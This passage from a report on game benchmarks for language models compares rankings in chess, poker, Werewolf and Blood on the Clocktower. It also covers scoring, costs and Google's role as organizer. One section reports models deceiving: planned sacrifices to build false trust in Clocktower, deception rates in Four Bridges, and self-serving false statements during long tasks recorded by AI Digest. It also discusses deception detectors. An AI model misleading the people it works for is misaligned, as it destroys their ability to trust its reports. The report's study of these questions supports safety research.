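All three models were old by June 2026, so newer ones may handle the Jester better. But the experiment shows that a model can win every game of two-sided Werewolf as the village and then fail when a player who acts suspiciously might want to be exiled. So a high village win rate in Game Arena is weak evidence that a model understands other players' motives.

### When stated confidence is wrong

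A model can also win without knowing the state of the game. Joshi (2026) tested this in August, in *Confident at the moment of action*, with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves after each transfer.

On every turn, the model chose a move and gave a probability for each square where it thought the enemy Regent might be. The opponent was a simple program with fixed rules. The software logged every transfer, so Joshi could check the model's beliefs against the facts instead of relying on self-reports, as *WOLF* does.

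Joshi looked at captures where the model had estimated at least a 50% chance that the captured piece was the Regent. A model with accurate confidence would be right in at least half of them.

| Model | Correct captures | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
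| Gemini 3 Flash, larger output limit | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

Flash-Lite's low score held up in two separate batches, with 0 correct out of 22 and then 1 out of 40. The other samples are too small to rank the models. The results do follow the order of Game Arena's chess leaderboard, but raising Gemini 3 Flash's output limit changed its rate by 11 percentage points, so the order may depend heavily on settings.

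Joshi also used the Brier score, which squares the difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Giving a 70% chance to a piece that isn't the Regent scores 0.49, while giving it 7% scores about 0.005. Flash-Lite averaged 0.14 on its captures, worse than the 0.02 it would have averaged by treating every enemy piece as equally likely to be the Regent.

Finding the Regent may have been close to impossible. None of the prediction methods Joshi tried reliably beat that equal guess, not even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, partly because the opponent made transfers at almost random times. Flash-Lite's mistake was therefore failing to report its uncertainty, rather than failing to find the piece.

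Flash-Lite's moves also had little to do with its stated beliefs. When it had named at least two candidates for the Regent, 74% of its captures took a piece that wasn't on the list. In one game it gave one square a 70% chance of holding the Regent and another 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece happened to be the Regent.

Game Arena would record that game as a win because, as Joshi points out, none of its rankings measures what a model believed about the hidden information. Poker would be an easy place to start measuring this. Before each action, the harness could prompt the model for the probability that its opponent holds each of a few types of hand, then compare the answer with the opponent's actual cards, which it already has. For social games, Joshi describes MafiaScope, which polls players about one another's roles after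 every public statement in the game Mafia. It puts the questions to a copy of each player, so the answers can't affect the game.

### Blood on the Clocktower

Newer models have played Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Nearly every player has a special power, and some information is false even when nobody is lying. The evil players know who their teammates are. One of them is the Demon, who kills each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon.

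The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games between models. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, so Astra should win about 92% of games between them. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Astra in September.

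Patel describes a game in which Astra's evil team beat Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One teammate had a power that didn't require staying alive, so it privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The village executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to check the dead confirmed that the executed player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and went on to win.

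This is more sophisticated than Taylor's vote in the earlier Werewolf game against Jamie, a partner who was already lost. Astra's team planned the sacrifice and anticipated how a truthful player would confirm the story.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose at once. The village had correctly accused the Demon, but another evil player would become the new Demon if he died, so the game would continue. She joined the accusers and proposed a test: if the game continued after his execution, the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next. The Saint called this a "fair deal".

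Accepting it was a serious planning error by the older model. In the standard game, all players know which powers might be in play, so the Saint could have asked whether the game might continue for another reason. Patel sees limits in current models' long-range strategy and reasoning generally, despite the improvement over 2026. These two games show the models at their best, and an Elo rating against other models doesn't show how often their plans fail. In one of Foaster's older games, a wolf played by Kimi K2 made a simpler mistake. It publicly analyzed the previous night's attack and named the target, which an ordinary villager couldn't have known.

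The top-rated model may not be the best liar, although Patel's title suggests a ranking of liars. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's advantage comes from playing the good roles, because its models are more skeptical of isolated evidence. In the evil roles, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did almost equally well. If that secondhand account is right, the overall rating mostly reflects how hard a model is to fool.

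A separate leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, shows how one rating can hide such differences. Its top two models had nearly identical ratings:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

With so few matches, luck could explain the different profiles. But the two win rates are more useful than the rating for studying deception.

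Game Arena mixed models within teams, but Patel used only one model per team. Copies of the same model may coordinate more easily, so some of Astra's success could depend on being teamed with itself.

### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

Games are a practical way to study deception because nobody gets hurt, the software records each player's role, and researchers can replay a situation hundreds of times. Mittal argues that researchers have to elicit deception before they can measure or reduce it, but also warns that the method behind the Jester's lessons could produce deceptive prompts for use outside a game.

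The main objection to Werewolf as a test of deception is that the rules require a werewolf to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, raises a similar doubt about tests that prompt a model to act deceptively. The model may treat the prompt as a request to play a character, with no intention of making anyone believe something false. The researchers asked models how plausible the prompts in an honesty test called MASK were, and the larger and newer models generally rated most of them implausible. A werewolf's role is even more obviously fictional than the situations in those prompts.

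More lying doesn't necessarily mean more winning, either. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports on models playing Among Us, another game about hidden impostors. Deceptive language increased with the number of players ejected, and outright falsehoods tended to go with losing. The deception looks more like self-defense under pressure than a winning strategy. A model could therefore rank low as a werewolf and still lie often.

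Making lying optional is one way to avoid the objection. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), the model plays a secret Fascist leader, and the other players ask which side it is on. A rule forbids lying but is not enforced, so the model will probably lose if it obeys the rule and may win if it breaks it. LieCraft, a hidden-role game by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, goes further by letting players choose their own ethical alignment.

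*Four Bridges* (2026) tests eight models in a game where one player has information that the others lack and can share it honestly or mislead them. All eight models deceived the other players, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. Werewolf can't show such differences because an honest werewolf has almost no way to win. When the other players knew that someone had inside information, but not who, six of the models deceived less, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 kept deceiving at a high rate.

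In the same study, two methods for making models more honest also worked in Four Bridges, although both were developed on scenarios in which a model reports on itself. This is some evidence that deception in the game has something in common with deception in those scenarios, but it doesn't show that a model that lies in games will mislead its users. The study includes only speculation that the same tendencies would appear wherever the incentives are similar.

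In AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, 16 models worked on open-ended tasks for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They made many false statements that served their own interests, but AI Digest found no case where a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so, though a model can intend to mislead without writing it down. The werewolves in Game Arena, by contrast, plan their deceptions explicitly, as the private reasoning in Patel's games also shows. A detector trained on the werewolves' reasoning might therefore miss the false claims in AI Digest's records.

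The most direct comparison would be between models' positions in a Werewolf ranking and how often each one misleads people during normal tasks, but none of these studies makes it. Eight models would be too few to learn much from it, because the correlation between game deception and everyday deception would have to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

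## The three rankings compared

Eight models played all three games, and GPT-5.2 was the only one to finish in the top three every time. The table ranks these eight against one another and leaves out models, such as o3, that did not play all three.

| Model | Chess | Werewolf | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 2 | 5 |
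| Grok 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |

### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are the same, around 0 if they have no relation, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the formula is:

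1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The top three models have the same ranks in chess and Werewolf, and the other five differ by one to three places. The squared differences add up to 32, so the rank correlation is 1 − 192/504, or 0.62.

| Games | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Werewolf | 8 | 0.62 |
| Poker and Werewolf | 8 | 0.21 |
| Chess and poker | 10 | 0.16 |

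These correlations are very rough. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so even 0.62 is too low. Leaving o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 out of the last row would reduce its correlation from 0.16 to 0.02.

The orders are more reliable than the correlations. Five of the February models reappear in the November 2026 ratings from Plomecka and colleagues, where they faced a mostly new field. The five kept their February order in both games. Of the five, Gemini 3 Flash was first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last in chess, while GPT-5.2 was first and GPT-5 mini last in poker. So luck can't be the main reason these models rank differently in the two games.

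The November ratings also cover 28 models that played both chess and poker. The rank correlation between the two games is 0.34, higher than in February but still weak.

### Is hidden information the reason?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the games test different kinds of strategic ability. The obvious way to divide the games is by hidden information, since chess has none and poker depends on it. The game Dark Hex makes it possible to check this division. Two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board, and a player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to play on top of it.

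If hidden information were the main reason for the reordering, Dark Hex should rank models much as poker does. It doesn't. These are the correlations for the same 28 models:

| Games | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chess and Dark Hex | 0.80 |
| Chess and checkers | 0.57 |
| Chess and poker | 0.34 |
| Poker and Dark Hex | 0.26 |

The chess ranking predicts the Dark Hex ranking better than it predicts the checkers ranking, even though both players see the whole board in chess and checkers but not in Dark Hex. The poker ranking differs most from the others.

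One possible reason is that chess and Dark Hex both require a model to read a board and plan ahead. Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI researchers rate the games they knew from 0 to 5 on six kinds of skill. For planning, chess scored 4.93, Dark Hex 4.25 and poker 2.93. But checkers scored 4.40, so planning alone doesn't explain why the chess ranking agrees better with the Dark Hex ranking than with the checkers ranking. Only four of the researchers rated Dark Hex, and they often disagreed.

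### Gemini's poker style

Much of the disagreement between the chess and poker rankings comes from Google's models. Without the two Gemini models, the February correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.62. Removing the worst-fitting models always raises a correlation, so this doesn't prove much by itself. But the same thing happened in November, when Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were fourth and fifth of the 28 models in chess, and last and second to last in poker. Without them, the November correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.58.

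Gemini 3 Pro folded too often, which plausibly explains its poker losses in February. This habit wasn't unique to Game Arena's prompt, since Vals AI also saw both Gemini 3 models play cautiously. It's unclear whether the later models lost for the same reason. Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth in poker, so not every Gemini model shares the weakness.

Excessive caution is still a lack of poker skill, but a narrow one. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro reasons badly about uncertainty in general, since the model came first in Werewolf, where it also had to act on incomplete information.

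### Scoring and prompts

Chess ratings are based on wins, draws and losses, whereas the February poker ranking was based on chips won. That helped Grok 4, which won many chips but few matchups. The November poker ratings are based on which model won each 100-hand match. The five models in both poker rankings kept the same relative order, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain why they rank differently in chess and poker. It may well explain the difference for Grok 4, which isn't in the November ranking.

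Anyone could check this by ranking the ten poker models on matches won in the released February games. A researcher could also use those games to study Gemini 3 Pro's caution, by running every hand it folded before the flop through a poker solver and estimating how much those folds cost.

All the models received the same poker advice, so measuring its effect requires new games. A fair experiment would remove the recommendation to play game-theory-optimal poker and see whether the ranking changed. At the November average of about $35 per 100-hand match, 200 matches between two models would cost about $7,000.

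There is some evidence that the setup matters. In September 2026 the platform re-entered eight models, five of them Claude models, with an updated harness, and their combined ratings across all games rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 unchanged models moved by between −27 and +19 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, climbing from 21st to 13th among the 23 models in both versions of the ranking. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still last in chess with the new harness, so the old one probably wasn't the main reason it played poorly in February.

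### Strength for the price

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model plays at least as well for the same price or less. Someone using a model off the frontier could switch to one that is cheaper, stronger or both.

In the February Werewolf games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found three models on the frontier. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning was the cheapest of the three, Gemini 3 Flash was much stronger and cost slightly more, and Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest. The chess frontier was broadly similar, but the poker frontier differed. The strongest model in each game is on the frontier by definition, so the chess frontier included Gemini 3 Pro and the poker frontier included GPT-5.2.

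The November figures allow a more exact comparison. These are the models on each frontier, with the average cost of a turn:

| Game | Model | Cost per turn | Elo in that game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.21¢ | 595 |
| Chess | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.19¢ | 1399 |
| Chess | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.19¢ | 1459 |
| Chess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15.96¢ | 1648 |
| Poker | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.20¢ | 358 |
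| Poker | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.39¢ | 377 |
| Poker | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.19¢ | 417 |
| Poker | GPT-6 Astra | 21.65¢ | 439 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash is good value in both chess and poker. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 13 times as much per turn and should score about 81% against Flash. In poker, GPT-6 Astra costs about 16 times as much and should win only about 59% of its matches against Flash, partly because luck often decides a 100-hand match.

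These prices depend on how much each model writes before it answers. Grok 4.7 used about 30,000 tokens per chess turn, while Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200 and had a much higher rating.

### Google as organizer and contestant

Google runs a contest that its own models often win. The November paper lists a Google DeepMind affiliation for every author, so no one outside the company shared responsibility for the method.

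GPT-5.2 won at poker, and the code and game records are public, so crude favoritism is unlikely. An OpenAI model also ranks first in the November poker table, and a Google model ranks last.

Google's control over the games, rules and prompts is the bigger concern. In November, Google had six of the top seven models in chess but none of the top four in poker, so a suite with more chess-like games would tend to favor its models, even if every game were fair.

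Google's staff also know which games are coming before other companies do. Nothing in the two papers suggests that Gemini's developers used this advance knowledge, but readers can't rule it out by inspecting the open code.

The November games cost about $1.44 million at public prices, including $1.04 million for poker. Outsiders can afford to check individual matchups, but few could afford to rerun the whole benchmark.

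Kelly's description of the platform as "independent" would be more convincing if a group outside Google chose the games and approved the prompts before any model played. Rival companies could also comment on the harness in advance. That would have helped Anthropic, given how much its models gained from the September update.

### New models and new games

Companies replace their models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, and then nobody can run new games with them. The platform stopped scheduling six models in early October 2026, including o3, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the eleven models from February, only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were still playing in November.

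A lead can disappear quickly. By the end of March, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost 200 points ahead of the previous leader in a new game, Four in a Row, according to The Aggregate Digest, but in November it was eighth.

Four in a Row resembles Connect Four. The November suite has ten games:

- **Board games with nothing hidden:** chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group.
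- **Two-player games with hidden information:** poker, Dark Hex, and Bargaining, in which players divide a set of items without knowing what each is worth to the other.
- **Team games:** Word Association, which resembles Codenames, and Coin Game, in which teammates collect coins without being able to talk.

Google named Go and poker as the next games when it launched the platform in 2025, but Go isn't among the ten. Werewolf isn't either, because its mixed teams don't fit the new rating system, which fills each team with copies of one model.

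Some of the added games have a skill ceiling that chess doesn't have in practice. Four in a Row and checkers are solved games. With perfect play, the first player always wins Four in a Row, and checkers ends in a draw. Once two models play such a game perfectly, their results can't show which is better.

These were the leaders on 11 November, with their places in chess and poker:

| Model | Combined rating | Chess (of 39) | Poker (of 28) |
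|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416–432) | 1 | Not played |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354–368) | 5 | Not played |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349–364) | 8 | Not played |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306–321) | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277–290) | 9 | 3 |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 isn't in the ranking. The top three models have no poker results because the poker data stop on 8 October. That gap affects all three leading companies and may be due to cost. Still, the best overall model hasn't played poker, the game in which earlier Gemini models did worst.

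### One rating for every game

In September, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues listed a combined rating and a more efficient schedule as future work. By November both were in use.

The combined rating pools the results of all ten games and applies the same method as the chess ratings. Each result has a weight of 1 divided by the number of results for its game, so every game has the same total weight. There were 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess games, so one chess game counts about 3.4 times as much as one poker match.

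February's chess scale set the weakest model to zero, so a new weakest model would shift every score. The combined scale instead fixes the average rating of 15 models that haven't changed. When 16 new models joined, only two of the 105 pairs among those 15 switched places. Individual ratings can still move. For example, GPT-5.5 lost 27 points without any change to the model.

The top of the ranking is fairly robust. Dropping any one game leaves the same four models in the top four. Six other ways of combining the games each reorder 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models.

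But a combined rating doesn't show how much a model's results vary between games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of its nine games and last among 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn there as any other model, so a technical limit may explain that result. In an earlier version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only four points apart. When they played each other, Opus won 54 of 68 games across the four board games other than chess, lost all eight chess games, and lost 118 of 200 poker matches. Their combined ratings are therefore little help in choosing between them for a particular task.

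Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption of one underlying strength is a limitation. Weighting the games equally is also a choice. Half of them are board games with no hidden information, so those games account for half the rating.

### Spending games where they matter

The new scheduler estimates how confident it can be that the higher-rated model in each pair is really stronger. While confidence is 95% or less, the pair keeps its full quota, which is 40 games in chess and 200 matches in poker. Above 95%, the share of the quota that remains is:

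1 − ((confidence − 0.95) / 0.05)³

At 98% confidence the pair keeps 78% of its quota, at 99% it keeps 49%, and at 100% it keeps none. If later results reduce the confidence, the games resume.

Across the ten games, this cut the number of games played by about 62% and saved an estimated $2.37 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used almost 96% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16%.

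In the replay of an earlier chess tournament, the method put closely matched pairs of models in the right order 75% of the time, compared with 61% when the same number of games was spread evenly. But its ratings were slightly further from those of the full tournament.

### Do the scores predict useful work?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the skills these games test are "directly applicable to real-world decision-making under uncertainty", and give financial strategy, supply-chain planning and disaster response as examples. Neither Game Arena paper compares game scores with performance at such work.

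A simple first test would be to compare the game results with the scores on coding, research and office tasks already published for many of the 39 models. With 39 models, a correlation above about 0.32 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which could produce such a correlation on its own. A more useful test would be whether adding game results to ordinary exam scores improves predictions of how well models do these tasks. Poker is a good candidate because its ranking differs so much from the others, but that difference would be useful only if it matched differences in how well the models do the tasks.
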